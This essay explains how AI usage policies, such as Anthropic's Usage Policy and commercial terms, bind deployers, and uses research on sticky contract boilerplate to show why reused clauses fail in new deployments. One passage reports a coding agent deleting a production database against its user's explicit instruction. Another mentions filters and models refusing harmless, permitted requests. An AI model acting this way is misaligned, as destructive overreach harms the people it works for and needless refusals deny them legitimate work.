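# Why reused boilerplate fails when AI usage policies meet novel deployments

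## What AI usage terms are and how they reach an AI system

AI usage terms are the contracts and policies in which the developer of an AI model sets out what other people may do with it. Websites and social networks have long had similar rules. *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models*, a 2024 Stanford University study by Klyman, explains that these rules are harder to write for AI because a general-purpose model can in principle produce any type of content, so the developer has to pick out the unwanted uses from an open-ended range. Lawmakers had left most of that choice to the companies.

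Much of the wording in AI usage terms is boilerplate, standard contract text that drafters reuse with little or no change. Reuse saves money and does little harm while the product stays the same. But AI models change quickly, and customers keep finding new uses for them. A novel deployment is a use with features the drafters did not consider. For example, a firm might let a model steer a warehouse robot under rules written for a chat window. Someone then has to decide whether the old terms cover the new use. Who decides, and how much the decision matters, depends on how the terms reach the AI system.

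### The documents

Terms of service are the general contract between a company and its customers, covering payment, ownership, liability and termination. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has one set for individuals on its Free, Pro and Max plans and another for businesses, including those that connect their own software to Claude through its programming interface (API).

A usage policy (also called an acceptable-use policy) lists the uses a developer permits, restricts or forbids. Developers make it binding, as Klyman explains, by writing it into their terms of service or a licence. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* do this in a single clause that incorporates the Usage Policy "by reference", so a business that accepts the terms also accepts the policy, even if no one there has read it.

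A model licence applies when a developer lets anyone download a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system. It sets the terms for copying, changing and passing on the model, and some developers add behavioural-use clauses, which forbid certain uses. Klyman's examples include Meta's licence for Llama 2 and the licence for Falcon 180B, whose developer, the Technology Innovation Institute, also barred users from offering the model to others through an API. Once a developer has given away the weights, it cannot respond to a breach by suspending the user's account.

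Large customers may instead negotiate an enterprise contract, whose terms can differ from the published policy. Klyman saw this as a problem because regulators and the public may assume the published policy applies to every customer. Model cards, the data sheets that developers publish with a new model, often list "out-of-scope" uses too, but they are not enforceable contracts.

Putting usage rules in a policy separate from the contract makes them easier for the developer to change. TechTarget's *Business vs. provider*, a 2026 guide for corporate buyers, notes that a provider can rewrite a separate policy whenever it likes, whereas both sides must agree to change a contract. The need for agreement applies to negotiated contracts but much less to standard online terms. Anthropic, for example, may also update its Commercial Terms on its own, normally with 30 days' notice. A customer who wants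 a veto over changes has to negotiate for one.

### One product, four parties

Suppose a travel company builds a customer-service chatbot on Claude and gets the model through Amazon Bedrock, a service where Amazon Web Services (AWS) offers models from many developers. Anthropic is the developer, AWS is the cloud provider, the travel company is the deployer, and the traveller who types a question is the end user.

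AWS's *Serverless Third-Party Models on Amazon Bedrock* lists Anthropic as the seller of Claude, and the travel company accepts Anthropic's commercial terms by using the model. Under those terms, Anthropic may not train models on the company's content, must defend the company against claims that authorised paid use infringes somebody's intellectual property, and must give 30 days' notice to end the contract for convenience. But Anthropic may suspend access as soon as it reasonably believes that the company or any of its users is breaking the Usage Policy. It then owes only "reasonable efforts" to give written notice, and it accepts no liability for the resulting losses.

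The ban on training is also a default rule, one that applies unless the parties agree otherwise. Under Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms*, a customer can switch on "Development Partner Mode", which lets Anthropic train on what that customer submits.

AWS hosts the model and collects the fees but is not the seller here. Its rules still apply, because Anthropic requires customers to follow the cloud provider's policies as well as its own. According to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, AWS may run automated checks for breaches of its own rules or those of the model's developer. What AWS and Anthropic owe each other depends on their own agreement, and Klyman found it unclear how far such partnership agreements alter a developer's policy. The arrangement also varies by model. AWS itself sells most of the Qwen models, which the Chinese company Alibaba develops, and points the customer to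 the model's public licence. If the travel company swapped Claude for one of these models, its chatbot might look the same to travellers while the model came from a different seller under different documents.

The deployer bears most of the responsibility. The travel company answers for all activity under its account and must judge whether the model's output suits its purpose. If a third party sues Anthropic because one of the travel company's users broke the Usage Policy, the travel company must defend Anthropic and pay any judgment. The contract generally caps each side's liability at the previous 12 months' fees, but the cap does not apply to this duty.

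Anthropic's *Usage Policy* applies to "anyone who submits inputs", expressly including end users of products that other firms build on Claude, such as the traveller. However, the traveller has signed nothing with Anthropic, and a contract ordinarily binds only those who enter into it. In practice the policy reaches the traveller through the travel company, which could lose its access if the traveller misbehaves and so has a reason to write similar rules into its own terms. In its terms for Google's cloud, Anthropic (2024) required customers to use "reasonable efforts" to make their end users comply. The present Commercial Terms omit that phrase and extend the restriction to "Customer and its Users". Firms that buy Claude for their own staff must tell them that the Usage Policy applies, but a traveller using the booking assistant could easily never hear of it.

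The clause that makes the policy part of the contract is itself boilerplate. The same sentence, including a parenthesis giving the policy's former name, appears in Anthropic's Commercial Terms, the copy on Bedrock, Anthropic's terms for schools and the version that the reseller Carahsoft offers to US government buyers. Some of the surrounding text is tailored, meaning written for a particular use, sector or customer. The school terms add rules on student records, and the government version limits a federal agency's duties under the data-processing addendum to those in federal law.

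### The anatomy of one policy

Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) announced the current text on 8 October, effective 12 November 2026. Anthropic revises the policy every year and described most of the latest changes as clarifications of existing rules, with new examples showing how they apply now that Claude does longer and more independent work.

The first of the policy's three parts, the Universal Usage Standards, contains prohibitions that apply to every user and every use. Its fifteen headings range from weapons, attacks on computer systems and the sexual exploitation of children to spam, erotic chat and, new in this revision, sustained cruelty toward Anthropic's own models. The rules under them vary widely in scope. One forbids altering a biological agent to make it resist medical countermeasures, while another forbids breaking any other law that applies where the user is.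 Klyman calls clauses like the second catch-all prohibitions and acknowledges that they are useful because they cover what nobody listed and change as the law changes.

Several headings contain exceptions. The heading on computer systems allows security testing with the owner's authorisation, and the surveillance heading allows tracking that people have agreed to, such as fraud checks on a bank account. In both cases, the same request to the model may be allowed or forbidden depending on a fact outside the conversation.

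The second part, the High-risk Use Case Requirements, sets two conditions on AI recommendations in eleven areas, including medicine, credit, housing, employment and immigration status. A qualified person with authority to change the recommendation must "meaningfully review" it before it reaches the individual as advice or becomes a decision, and the individual must be told that AI produced it. Anthropic applies these requirements to adjusting a particular patient's dose but not to explaining how a treatment works. Where the law allows, an insurer may pay a claim in full without human review, but a person must review any partial approval. The eleven areas exclude decisions to arrest, charge or sentence people because the first part bans using AI for them, even with a human reviewer. A further set of requirements covers machines that act on a model's output without human approval.

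The third part, the Additional Use Case Guidelines, requires chatbots and agents that communicate directly with outsiders to disclose that they are AI, at the start of each session or in the product's interface. An agent is an AI system that takes actions through tools, browsers or machines, often over many steps without a person approving each one. Products for minors must follow extra guidance, software in Anthropic's directories has its own policy, and anyone who builds or deploys an agent is responsible for ensuring that its actions comply with the rest of the text.

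In the preamble, Anthropic commits to updating the policy as it learns about "unanticipated risks". It thereby acknowledges that the policy is part of an incomplete contract, meaning one that does not settle what happens in some situations that may arise. Anthropic also reserves the right to tailor the restrictions for certain government customers if it judges the contract and the safeguards adequate to limit the harm. In both cases Anthropic, as the developer, decides what to adjust.

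### Three routes from text to behaviour

None of these documents binds Claude, because a contract places duties on people and companies, and a model is not a party to one. The wording of a clause affects what an AI system does only through a contractual duty on a person, technical enforcement, or training.

The contractual route depends on people deciding to follow the policy. A lawyer at the travel company reads it, an engineer adds a notice that the assistant is an AI, and a manager drops a feature that would break the rules. Fear of suspension or a lawsuit helps, but much of the effect does not depend on enforcement. Klyman argued that most companies and users are not bad actors and may follow a clear policy even where nobody checks. He was less hopeful about those who are. At the time of his study, no one had tested the use restrictions in one well-known family of open licences in court,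 and hardly anyone was paid to enforce them.

Technical enforcement acts on the system or the account. Software filters can block a request or an answer, monitoring can pick out a suspicious pattern, and staff can then warn, slow down, suspend or ban the customer. Anthropic does all of this, but says that hitting a block "does not by itself indicate a violation". Filters block some legitimate work that the terms allow, so Anthropic runs verification programmes in which security researchers and life scientists can apply for adjusted safeguards.

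Enforcement also depends on who can see the traffic. On Bedrock, Anthropic ordinarily can't see what customers type or what Claude answers, and AWS does most of the monitoring. Anthropic makes an exception for models it designates as "Covered Models". It may keep and review their inputs and outputs for safety, even where it had promised a customer not to retain data.

The third route is to train the model on a description of how it should behave. Klyman calls this a model behaviour policy and distinguishes it from a usage policy, which applies to what users do. Developers often train with reinforcement learning from human feedback, which uses people's ratings of the model's answers to shift it toward the answers they prefer. Early behaviour policies closely followed usage policies. OpenAI removed some content that violated its policies from GPT-4's training data and then tuned the model to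 refuse certain requests. Meta trained Llama 2 against a list of risks that closely matched the prohibitions in its licence. Anthropic tested how often Claude 3 refused harmless requests as violations. Behaviour policies also cover matters that usage policies don't. Many developers train their models to be polite, though no rule stops a user from asking for something rude. Some now publish long specifications, such as OpenAI's Model Spec.

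A fourth route, putting the rule in the model's instructions, is unreliable because the model may not follow them. Baracaldo (2026), in *From Alignment to Access Control*, a paper from IBM Research, calls this "Pretty Please" enforcement. Her main example is a coding agent that deleted a company's production database after its user had clearly told it to change nothing. The instruction was exact, and software outside the model could have enforced it by denying the agent permission to delete. Baracaldo accepts written rules as guidance for a model but objects when people mistake them for a control. She argues that training is better than a prompt because it makes violations rarer, but that no method has yet eliminated them, so a trained model is still only one of the several layers of defence a system needs.

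She recommends matching the mechanism to the rule. A concrete rule, such as a ban on access to a certain file, should have a mechanism that gives the same result every time. A vague rule, such as one against flattering the user, can only have a mechanism that works some of the time, because no program can test for flattery exactly. Usage policies contain both kinds. A program can nearly check "Do not create accounts by automation", but deciding whether cruelty is "needless" or review is "meaningful" takes judgment, whether a person or a program does the checking.

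The three routes do not work equally well for every clause. A ban on writing malware can reach the system through all of them, since the customer promises not to ask for it, a filter looks for it, and the model is trained to refuse. The exception for authorised security testing is harder to apply because the model has only the user's claim to have permission. Anthropic's verification programme for security work is one way to bring that outside information into the system. The rule that a qualified person must review a loan refusal depends mostly on the contract, because the review is due after the output has left the model, and neither the model nor a filter can tell whether anyone qualified carried it out. In a novel deployment, the effect of such a clause depends on how the deployer interprets wording that was written for a different use.

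## Why standard clauses outlive their purpose and lose their meaning

Contract scholars call a clause sticky when it stays the same after the reasons for it have changed. Most of their evidence comes from bonds, mergers and other large deals, where one would most expect careful drafting because both sides have a lot of money at stake and can afford good lawyers.

### Why drafters keep old text

Keeping old text is often sensible. *Stickiness and Incomplete Contracts* (Nyarko, 2019) discusses the standard account of its benefits, by Kahan and Klausner, two law professors who studied corporate bonds in the 1990s. A clause that lawyers have used many times has learning benefits, because they know how it works and can draft it quickly. A clause that many other companies use also has network benefits, because courts are more likely to have interpreted it and investors already know it. A company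 that writes its own version gives up both. New wording brings network benefits only after others adopt it, so each company may wait for the rest. A whole market can then keep a clause that most companies would replace if they could all switch together.

Another explanation, which doesn't require anyone to be careless, is that the person who drafts a clause usually isn't the one who loses money if it fails. Suppose a clause has a flaw that carries a 1% chance of a loss of 10,000, and rewriting it would cost 50. The expected loss is 100, so the revision is worth making. But suppose the drafter works for a fixed fee, so the extra work is unpaid, and would bear only a tenth of the loss, for instance through a damaged reputation. Revising the clause would then cost the drafter 50 and reduce their expected loss by only 10, so the clause stays, and the client and the drafter together are worse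 off by 50 in expectation.

More generally, let *p* be the chance of the loss, *L* its size, *C* the cost of the revision and *s* the drafter's share of the loss. The revision benefits the two of them together when *pL* > *C*, but the drafter will make it only when *spL* > *C*. With the figures above, the drafter's share would have to be more than half.

The client could offer to pay for the revision, but only if it knew about the flaw, and it relies on the drafter to notice flaws. But if the drafter uses one template for ten clients who all face the same risk, a single revision still costs 50 and saves the drafter 100. A firm that maintains its templates should therefore revise more than a lawyer who copies the last deal and thinks only about the current one.

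### Missing forum clauses

Nyarko tested these explanations on the forum-selection clause, which is easy to understand and, by Nyarko's estimate, costs no more than $5,000 to negotiate and draft. The clause names the court or arbitration body that will hear any dispute. Without one, a company may have to fight the same case in several states. The telecommunications company Sprint had left the clause out of its agreements with ten regional partners, and some of them sued in both Delaware and Illinois to stop Sprint's merger with Nextel. The litigation became so costly that Sprint ended it by buying eight of the ten, one of them for $4.3 billion.

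His sample consisted of the "material contracts" that companies filed with the US Securities and Exchange Commission from 2000 to 2016. Removing duplicates and amendments left 507,852 contracts from 18,641 companies. He labelled 48,949 paragraphs by hand and used most of them to train a program to recognise forum clauses. On the rest, the program found 94% of the clauses that chose a court and nearly all of those that chose arbitration. Although 75% of the contracts named the law that governed them, only 44% had a forum clause, so the courts' default rules on where to sue applied to the rest. Most companies included the clause in some contracts and omitted it from others, so they evidently had no policy on it.

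Nyarko then compared pairs of similar contracts between the same parties. A change of law firm roughly doubled the probability that only one contract in a pair had a forum clause, while a change of the company's own chief lawyer made little or no difference. To check whether companies were choosing law firms whose templates they liked, he looked at companies that had to find a new firm because theirs had collapsed. The change of firm still affected whether their contracts had the clause. He also traced 49 lawyers who had moved from collapsed firms. Those who changed their drafting practice kept their clients about as often as those who didn't.

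Whether a contract had a forum clause depended mostly on its first draft. Nyarko could often tell which law firm had supplied the template by comparing the opening tenth of the contract with both firms' earlier work. When the template had a forum clause, the final contract had one 87% of the time, compared with 15% when it did not. The other firm's usual practice had virtually no effect, which suggests that the lawyers almost never negotiated the clause.

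Changes in the law had no visible effect on the use of forum clauses either. In June 2011 the US Supreme Court reduced the number of states where a plaintiff could sue a company, and in December 2013 it told federal courts to enforce forum clauses in all but exceptional cases. Both changes made the clauses more valuable, yet companies kept using them at the rate Nyarko had forecast from the earlier trend.

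These results are hard to explain by learning or network benefits, because nobody gains experience with a clause by omitting it, and companies that omit it do not form a network. Nyarko thinks more likely causes are lawyers' incentives, their mistakes, or something scholars have yet to describe. He cautions that his study is observational and covers one clause of moderate importance, and he accepts that lawyers draft some other secondary terms in merger agreements with great care.

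### The pari passu clause

Almost nobody could explain the purpose of the pari passu clause, a standard term in government bonds, and the market was slow to change it even after a court ruling showed that it was dangerous.

In the traditional wording of the *pari passu* clause (Latin for "on equal footing"), a government promises that its bonds will rank equally with its other unsecured foreign debts. Rank matters for a company because it determines who gets paid first when a court divides up its assets in bankruptcy, but no court can do that to a country. *Systemic Risk of Contract* (Kastner, 2022) repeats the theory that lawyers copied the clause from corporate documents without realising that it meant nothing for a government.

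*Variation in Boilerplate* (Choi, Gulati and Scott, 2017) describes two ways a standard clause loses its meaning. In rote use, drafters repeat a clause until it becomes a ritual, and no lawsuit or industry group ever confirms what it is for. In encrustation, they add layers of legal jargon that make it harder to understand. Each makes the other worse. Once a clause is on the checklist of things every contract must contain, clients stop paying attention to it. Drafters who don't know its purpose then change the wording, and their version becomes the model for the next deal.

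By 2011 this had produced four versions of the pari passu clause. The oldest stated only that the bonds would rank equally with other debt. Another added the words "in right of payment". A rare version required the government to pay its creditors in proportion to what it owed them. The fourth made one of these wordings subject to mandatory law, which let the government block payments by changing its own law.

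Argentina's bonds contained the words "in right of payment." Argentina had defaulted and then agreed with most of its creditors to restructure the debt, but the investor NML Capital refused to take part and sued for full payment. NML argued that the clause required Argentina to pay all its creditors proportionately, so Argentina could not pay those who had cooperated unless it paid NML too. Argentina replied that it had promised only not to lower the legal rank of the bonds. A federal court in New York ruled for NML in December 2011, and an appeals court upheld the ruling in 2012. According to Kastner, this interpretation contributed to Argentina's default on $29 billion of debt in 2014.

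Most people in the market thought the courts were wrong. The appeals court pointed out that governments and lenders were free to draft a different clause in future. To see what they did, Choi and colleagues collected 691 bonds that 90 governments issued under foreign law, such as New York or English law, between June 2011 and December 2016.

| Year | Bonds in the sample | "In right of payment" | Oldest wording | With "mandatory law" added |
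|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2011 (from June) | 53 | 16 (30%) | 12 (23%) | 25 (47%) |
| 2012 | 133 | 33 (25%) | 34 (26%) | 63 (47%) |
| 2013 | 131 | 45 (34%) | 23 (18%) | 62 (47%) |
| 2014 | 131 | 41 (31%) | 34 (26%) | 54 (41%) |
| 2015 | 122 | 25 (20%) | 58 (48%) | 39 (32%) |
| 2016 | 121 | 10 (8%) | 84 (69%) | 26 (21%) |

From 2012 to 2014, governments issued 119 bonds with the wording that had just lost Argentina its case, and that wording was more common in 2013 than in 2011. Choi, Gulati and Scott (2017), in *The Black Hole Problem in Commercial Boilerplate*, date the first meaningful revisions to late 2014, by which time governments had issued trillions of dollars of bonds with an uncorrected clause. They call a term a "contractual black hole" when it has lost so much of its meaning that random variations in its wording appear and persist.

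The three scholars interviewed lawyers and officials, who gave four reasons for the delay. Nobody wanted to be the first to depart from the standard, because investors might react badly to unfamiliar words. A higher court might still reverse the ruling. Governments with many old bonds feared that new wording would cast doubt on the old. And the bankers and officials who issue a bond have usually moved on by the time the government gets into trouble, so, like the drafter in the example above, they gain little from improving its wording.

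The data support the worry about old bonds. Before October 2014, governments that had issued nothing between 2006 and mid-2011 used the "payment" wording in 13.5% of their bonds, while governments with earlier bonds used it in 32.9%. Of 21 governments already using it, only three switched to the oldest wording in that period. Others kept the clause and added text, such as a warning to investors about how a court might interpret it or a statement of what the government understood it to mean.

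Bond lawyers had moved faster on a clause they understood. Years before the New York case, a court in Brussels made a similar order against Peru, and the lawyers responded by rewriting collective action clauses, which set the share of bondholders who must agree to a change in a bond's terms. These clauses contained pages of voting rules, and rewriting them took about two and a half years. A short deletion or explanation would have dealt with the pari passu clause, but the lawyers left it unchanged. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is imperfect because the two clauses serve different purposes.

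The clause finally changed after three meetings in October 2014. Leading government-debt lawyers met at Columbia Law School to discuss why it had not changed. Government debt managers attended sessions on it at the annual meeting of the World Bank and the International Monetary Fund (IMF). A small group of New York lawyers met at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York to agree on a common plan. Two of the three scholars had organised the Columbia meeting to study the delay, and they admit they may have accidentally helped end it.

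After the meetings, governments converged on the oldest wording. Many had never used the "payment" version, so the New York ruling would have given them no reason to change if their wording had been a deliberate choice about risk. Twelve governments dropped the "mandatory law" addition, which had protected them best. Choi and colleagues conclude that the variations came from something closer to random mutation than to design. The IMF's recommendation of the oldest wording may also explain the convergence, but 22 of 24 governments that changed the core wording also took steps the IMF had not asked for, such as limiting the clause to foreign debt.

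In December 2016 the New York trial judge explained that he had ruled against Argentina partly because of its behaviour towards its creditors and the court, not just because of the wording. The lawyers who waited may therefore have been more sensible than they seemed.

### Clauses that move between contracts

Merger lawyers usually start from the text of an earlier deal and edit it heavily, but the edits don't necessarily improve the contract. Anderson and Manns compared agreements character by character. Nyarko reports that they concluded most of the editing was "editorial churning" rather than meaningful revision, and that others strongly contest this. Kastner cites their research to support the point that a form can drift as each negotiation leaves behind words that suited only that deal, until the text is no longer a good model for the next one.

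*Are M&A Lawyers Really Better Than Other Transactional Lawyers at Contract Drafting?* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2020) reports that lawyers working on private equity mergers adopted one new term much faster after 2013, while lawyers in four other fields hardly changed their habits. It also identifies about half a dozen encrustations common in governing-law clauses. Kastner notes that even private equity lawyers tend to add provisions without deleting any.

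Kastner focuses mainly on modular design, the practice of building a contract from separate clauses that lawyers can reuse across deals. "Modular drift" occurs when drafters move a clause into a different kind of transaction, where it may work differently. For example, the US Federal Arbitration Act of 1925 was meant for disputes between merchants, but companies put arbitration clauses into contracts with consumers and employees, and courts enforced them.

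Treating the same clause differently in different contexts also causes problems. Merger agreements usually let the buyer withdraw if the target company suffers a "material adverse effect". In *Akorn v. Fresenius* (2018), a Delaware court cited the suggestion that the harm should have to last longer when the buyer wants to run the company than when it plans to resell it. That makes sense if the court knows which kind of buyer is involved, but the agreement may not make this clear, and some buyers fit both descriptions.

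Standard clauses can also interfere with one another. Courts often let a company's affiliates rely on a forum clause they did not sign, but some courts have refused where the contract also said it gave no rights to outsiders, a sentence drafters routinely include. Probably no one who put both clauses in the same contract intended that result.

Kastner uses the term "latent triggers" for errors and overlooked connections that arise when people draft the parts of a deal separately. In one failed merger, the chemical company Canexus was due a fee if regulators had not approved the deal by a certain date. Companies awaiting approval often sign a separate agreement with the US competition authorities that extends the review, so a date in one document can affect the right to a payment in another. Canexus's successor later sued the antitrust lawyers for malpractice. Software engineers normally test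 how the parts of a program work together before release, but the real test of a contract usually comes when something has gone wrong, and the lawyers who then argue over the text are seldom those who wrote it.

### Doubts about the evidence

Much of this research infers what lawyers were thinking from what they wrote. West (2024) complains that scholars who have never spoken to practitioners cannot know for sure why lawyers draft as they do. He was replying to *Consequential Damages Clauses* (Chowdhury, Chudkowski and colleagues, 2024), which draws on interviews with merger lawyers about a puzzling damages clause. West gives the researchers credit for asking but thinks they still do not fully understand what they saw. But he agrees that "alien vomit", a phrase in their title, fairly describes some clauses he has come across.

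Bernstein (2017), in *Black Hole Apparitions*, criticises the black hole thesis, whose prototype is the pari passu clause. One clause cannot show how common the problem is, and Choi and colleagues concede that theirs may be a special case. Their best answer is that another part of the clause, the definition of the debts it covers, also converged after October 2014. Governments had previously defined those debts in plainly different ways, from foreign bonds alone to every obligation of the state. So the finding is not an accident of one word, but the evidence still comes from one market. Jennejohn and co-authors followed several clauses, including pandemic terms and #MeToo provisions, through more than 2,000 merger agreements over two decades and found no single pattern in how they evolved.

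*Dysfunction in Contract Drafting* (Adams, 2014) comes closest among the critics to accepting the diagnosis. Adams thinks the problem extends well beyond boilerplate, and he disputes the causes and the cure that Gulati and Scott proposed in an earlier book on the pari passu clause. His more recent *The Form Is Copy-and-Pasted, and So Is Everything Else*, on Adams on Contract Drafting, discusses a study based on about 170 interviews about problematic clauses in merger, loan and bond deals. The study emphasised lawyers' reliance on forms, but Adams argues that copying and pasting explains the evidence better. The distinction affects the remedy, because a form's owner, if it has one, can correct it once for everyone who uses it, while text that lawyers paste from deal to deal has no master copy.

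Coordination may still help. In *Revising Boilerplate*, Choi, Scott and Gulati (2020) blame stickiness on the short-sighted incentives of lawyers and bankers, and find that industry-wide events and large law firms can prompt revision. The earlier bond data only weakly support the point about large firms. Before October 2014, governments that used one of the three busiest law firms added warnings or explanations to their bonds at about six times the rate of other governments. But the effect was no longer statistically significant after controlling for Latin American governments, which tend to share a few New York firms and had seen Peru and Argentina lose in court.

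### Forms that one side writes

A software company writes its licence alone and the customer takes it or leaves it, whereas both sides of a merger have to accept the text. Marotta-Wurgler and Taylor compared the terms of 264 mass-market consumer software licences in 2003 and 2010. According to their abstract, which the consumer group Public Citizen published on its blog, 39% of the licences had materially changed at least one term, and some had changed as many as fourteen. The average licence had become several hundred words longer and more favourable to the seller, but no easier to read.

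So stickiness is weaker in mass-market forms but still there. Sellers could rewrite their terms whenever they liked, yet 61% of the licences went seven years without a material change. When sellers did change their terms, they tended to do so for their own benefit.

In *Learning in Standard Form Contracts*, Marotta-Wurgler and Dari-Mattiacci (2019) try to explain why some terms change and others don't. They argue that stickiness is "not a general phenomenon" and depends on whether the drafter can learn from experience with a term. For example, a seller that offers refunds finds out how many customers ask for them and what they cost, whereas a seller that refuses all refunds learns neither. The two researchers tested this idea on changes to business and consumer contracts over seven years and found that sellers were more likely to revise the terms that gave them a chance to learn.

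### What carries over to AI usage terms

An AI usage policy resembles a software licence more than a government bond, and several causes of the pari passu delay don't apply to it. Anthropic can change its Usage Policy for all its customers at once without waiting for competitors to move first, and it has no old bonds that keep the earlier wording for decades. It has revised the policy every year, which is more often than most sellers in Marotta-Wurgler and Taylor's sample revised their licences.

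A developer also has more reason to revise a flawed policy when it has many customers. Suppose a flaw exposes 1,000 customers to the same 1% chance of losing 10,000, for a total expected loss of 100,000. A developer that bears a tenth of that loss would gain from any revision that cost less than 10,000. The revision would cost well above the 50 in the earlier example, since a new rule may require new software filters, instructions for staff and notices to customers, but the developer pays that cost only once.

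The mismatch between who writes the text and who bears the loss does carry over, but it is now between the developer and the deployer. Anthropic's commercial terms put most of the liability on the deployer, so an unclear clause may cost the deployer far more than the developer. The developer may even benefit from some vagueness, because it is the first to decide what the clause means.

The research on learning suggests that clauses are likely to become outdated when developers get no feedback on how they work. A developer that monitors its service can see people trying to write malware and adjust the rule in response, but it gets no such feedback on whether a bank employee properly reviewed a loan refusal. If AI developers behave like the sellers in that study, they will revise the rules on malware often and leave the rules on human review mostly unchanged, even if the model's uses change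 a lot.

Companies can also reuse AI terms by rote. Court decisions and industry bodies help preserve the meaning of a standard term, but the use restrictions Klyman examined in one family of open licences were still untested in court in 2024. A developer that publishes examples and explains its changes, as Anthropic does, provides some of what the pari passu clause lacked. A company that copies the rule without the examples loses that benefit.

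Drift works a little differently in AI policies. In Kastner's cases, a lawyer moves a clause into a new kind of contract, but an AI rule can stay in place while the product changes. A rule about "outputs" that a developer wrote for a chat window later applies to an agent that sends emails and moves money. Because nobody copies or edits the text when this happens, nobody has a natural occasion to ask whether it still fits.

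Developers may also share a milder version of the bond issuers' worry about what new words imply about old ones. If a developer adds an explicit ban, a customer previously suspended for the same conduct might argue that the earlier text allowed it. Describing the change as a clarification makes that argument harder, and Anthropic described most of its 2026 changes that way.

Other AI terms are much more like bonds. Downloaded copies of a model often stay under their original licence. The developer can improve the wording in the licence for its next model, but then it has two versions in circulation and has to explain the difference. Changing a contract that a large customer has negotiated usually requires the customer's consent. When several developers use the same licence text, none of them can correct it for the others.

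## How AI usage terms are copied, combined and passed on

Companies that run AI models on their own servers mostly write their own usage policies, while developers who release model weights often attach a licence somebody else wrote. "Boilerplate" therefore describes the licences better than the policies. Researchers have compared the topics that policies cover and traced licence labels from one model to the next, but nobody appears to have measured how much wording the policies share or how long their clauses go unchanged.

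### What the policies have in common

Klyman's survey uses data from April 2024 and covers 30 developers, 19 of them based in the United States. Twelve had released the weights of their main model. Klyman collected each developer's use restrictions, whether they appeared in a separate policy, the terms of service or a licence. He went through them line by line and listed 127 distinct prohibited uses, giving two rules the same code only if their wording was nearly identical.

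The lists of prohibited uses varied widely in length, which suggests that the developers did not all copy one template. Anthropic's policy contained 69 prohibited uses, those of OpenAI and Cohere 46 each, and those of Reka and Writer, two smaller companies, 15 and 14. The policies most often prohibited disinformation and harassment, which 26 of the 30 explicitly banned. Privacy violations, discrimination and harm to children followed with 21 each. Only eight policies mentioned medical advice, seven mentioned weapons and four mentioned plagiarism.

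These counts measure topics, not copied text. Klyman's strict coding makes the policies look more varied than they are, because it counts bans on the same conduct separately when developers word them differently. Similar wording doesn't prove that developers copied one another. Chinese guidance from February 2024 lists 31 risks that providers of generative AI must prohibit, so Chinese policies may resemble one another because they all follow that list.

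Davidson, Burnat and colleagues (2026), in *Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms*, made a similar comparison of the terms that Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, OpenAI and xAI had in November 2025. They started from Anthropic's terms, the most detailed, checked the other four against them, and added whatever Anthropic's lacked. Of the 15 broad categories in their summary, only four appear in all five sets of terms: illegal activity, incitement to violence or hatred, child safety, and abuse of the provider's own platform. Anthropic's terms cover all 15 categories, partly because the categories came from Anthropic's and OpenAI's own headings. OpenAI's terms cover 13, Google's ten, DeepSeek's eight and xAI's seven. The result is still close to Klyman's, with the companies sharing a small core and differing a lot outside it.

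The ordinary legal terms around the use restrictions may be more uniform. *Terms of (Ab)Use* (2026), an analysis of generative AI services, cites research by Loos and Luzak on the terms of Google, Facebook, Twitter and other online services before they offered generative AI. Loos and Luzak found the same kinds of clause everywhere, including limits on the provider's liability and its right to change the service or end the contract on its own. *Terms of (Ab)Use* also mentions a study of 13 AI providers' terms, but that study covered copyright and data protection, not use restrictions.

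### One rule in three policies

Companies may word the same rule in ways that lead to different results. Four of the five providers, all but DeepSeek, had a rule about high-stakes decisions. The table compares Anthropic's current version with the OpenAI and xAI versions that Davidson and colleagues collected, which those companies may have revised since.

| | Anthropic, November 2026 | OpenAI, November 2025 | xAI, November 2025 |
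|---|---|---|---|
| What the rule covers | AI recommendations in eleven defined areas | High-stakes automation, with thirteen areas listed | High-stakes automation affecting safety, legal or material rights, or well-being |
| Areas outside the shared core | Include investments, tax and immigration status | Include critical infrastructure, government services, national security and migration | Any "other important decisions" about a person |
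| Law enforcement decisions | Banned, even with a human reviewer | On the list that requires human review | Not named |

All three rules cover credit, education, employment, housing, insurance, law and medicine. The overlap may come partly from legislation. Several of OpenAI's other areas, such as migration, law enforcement and product safety components, are also categories in the EU's AI Act.

The differences matter to a deployer that uses more than one model. Suppose a software company sells a case-management tool to police departments and copies OpenAI's clause into its customer terms. Its customers may conclude that the tool can recommend whom to investigate as long as an officer checks the result. If the company switches the tool to Claude, the same feature breaks Anthropic's policy, but customers can't tell that from the copied clause.

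The rules also differ in how much they define. Anthropic says the reviewer must have the training or experience to evaluate the output, and a licence where the law requires one. A rule that only requires human review could be met by a clerk who approves everything. xAI's catch-all wording covers decisions that nobody thought to list, but the deployer has to guess which decisions are important.

### Rules scattered across one policy

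The same rule may also appear several times in one policy. In October 2026 Anthropic acknowledged that its rules on deceptive activity had been "scattered" across the sections on elections, fraud, privacy and disinformation. It had seen state media, government propaganda offices and commercial firms use Claude to run networks of fake accounts and invented news sites. Anthropic said the old policy already prohibited this. But a customer checking whether a campaign was allowed would have had to read four sections. Anthropic gathered the rules into a new section that covers both political and commercial deception.

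Customers may see this as more than tidying. Rijo (2026), writing for the marketing industry in *Anthropic bans Claude-built fake sites aimed at gaming AI answers*, counts the ban on fake reviews and on networks of sites that steer search engines and AI answers among the biggest changes for marketers.

The consolidation also left some duplication. Anthropic's current policy bans fake personas both in the new section and under disinformation, and only the disinformation rule makes an exception for "clearly disclosed parody, satire, or fiction". A clearly labelled spoof of a newspaper probably complies with both, because the new section covers only personas created to mislead people. But a deployer that copied only the new section into its own terms would lose the exception. The elections section contains a third version, which forbids content that falsely appears to come from a real candidate,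 official or news outlet.

In its *usage policy update* for the September 2025 version, Anthropic acknowledged that its exceptions for back-office and analytical tools in law enforcement had sometimes made it hard to tell which uses were permitted. It rewrote the passage and said the rules had not changed. The current section on surveillance and law enforcement still has exceptions, listed in its last paragraph, for legal research by police and courts, content moderation and journalism. Exceptions keep a short rule from prohibiting legitimate work, but each one makes the rule harder to read.

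### Whether AI terms are sticky

Anthropic's policy has changed too much for the whole document to count as sticky. Rijo lists five versions, which took effect in September 2023, twice in June 2024, in September 2025 and in November 2026. The 2025 version replaced broad limits on political content with narrower ones after users complained that the old rules blocked policy research and civic education. The 2026 version dropped the ban on using personal data to target individual voters. It also lets Anthropic act if it suspects that a customer has broken the policy, rather than only if it learns of a violation.

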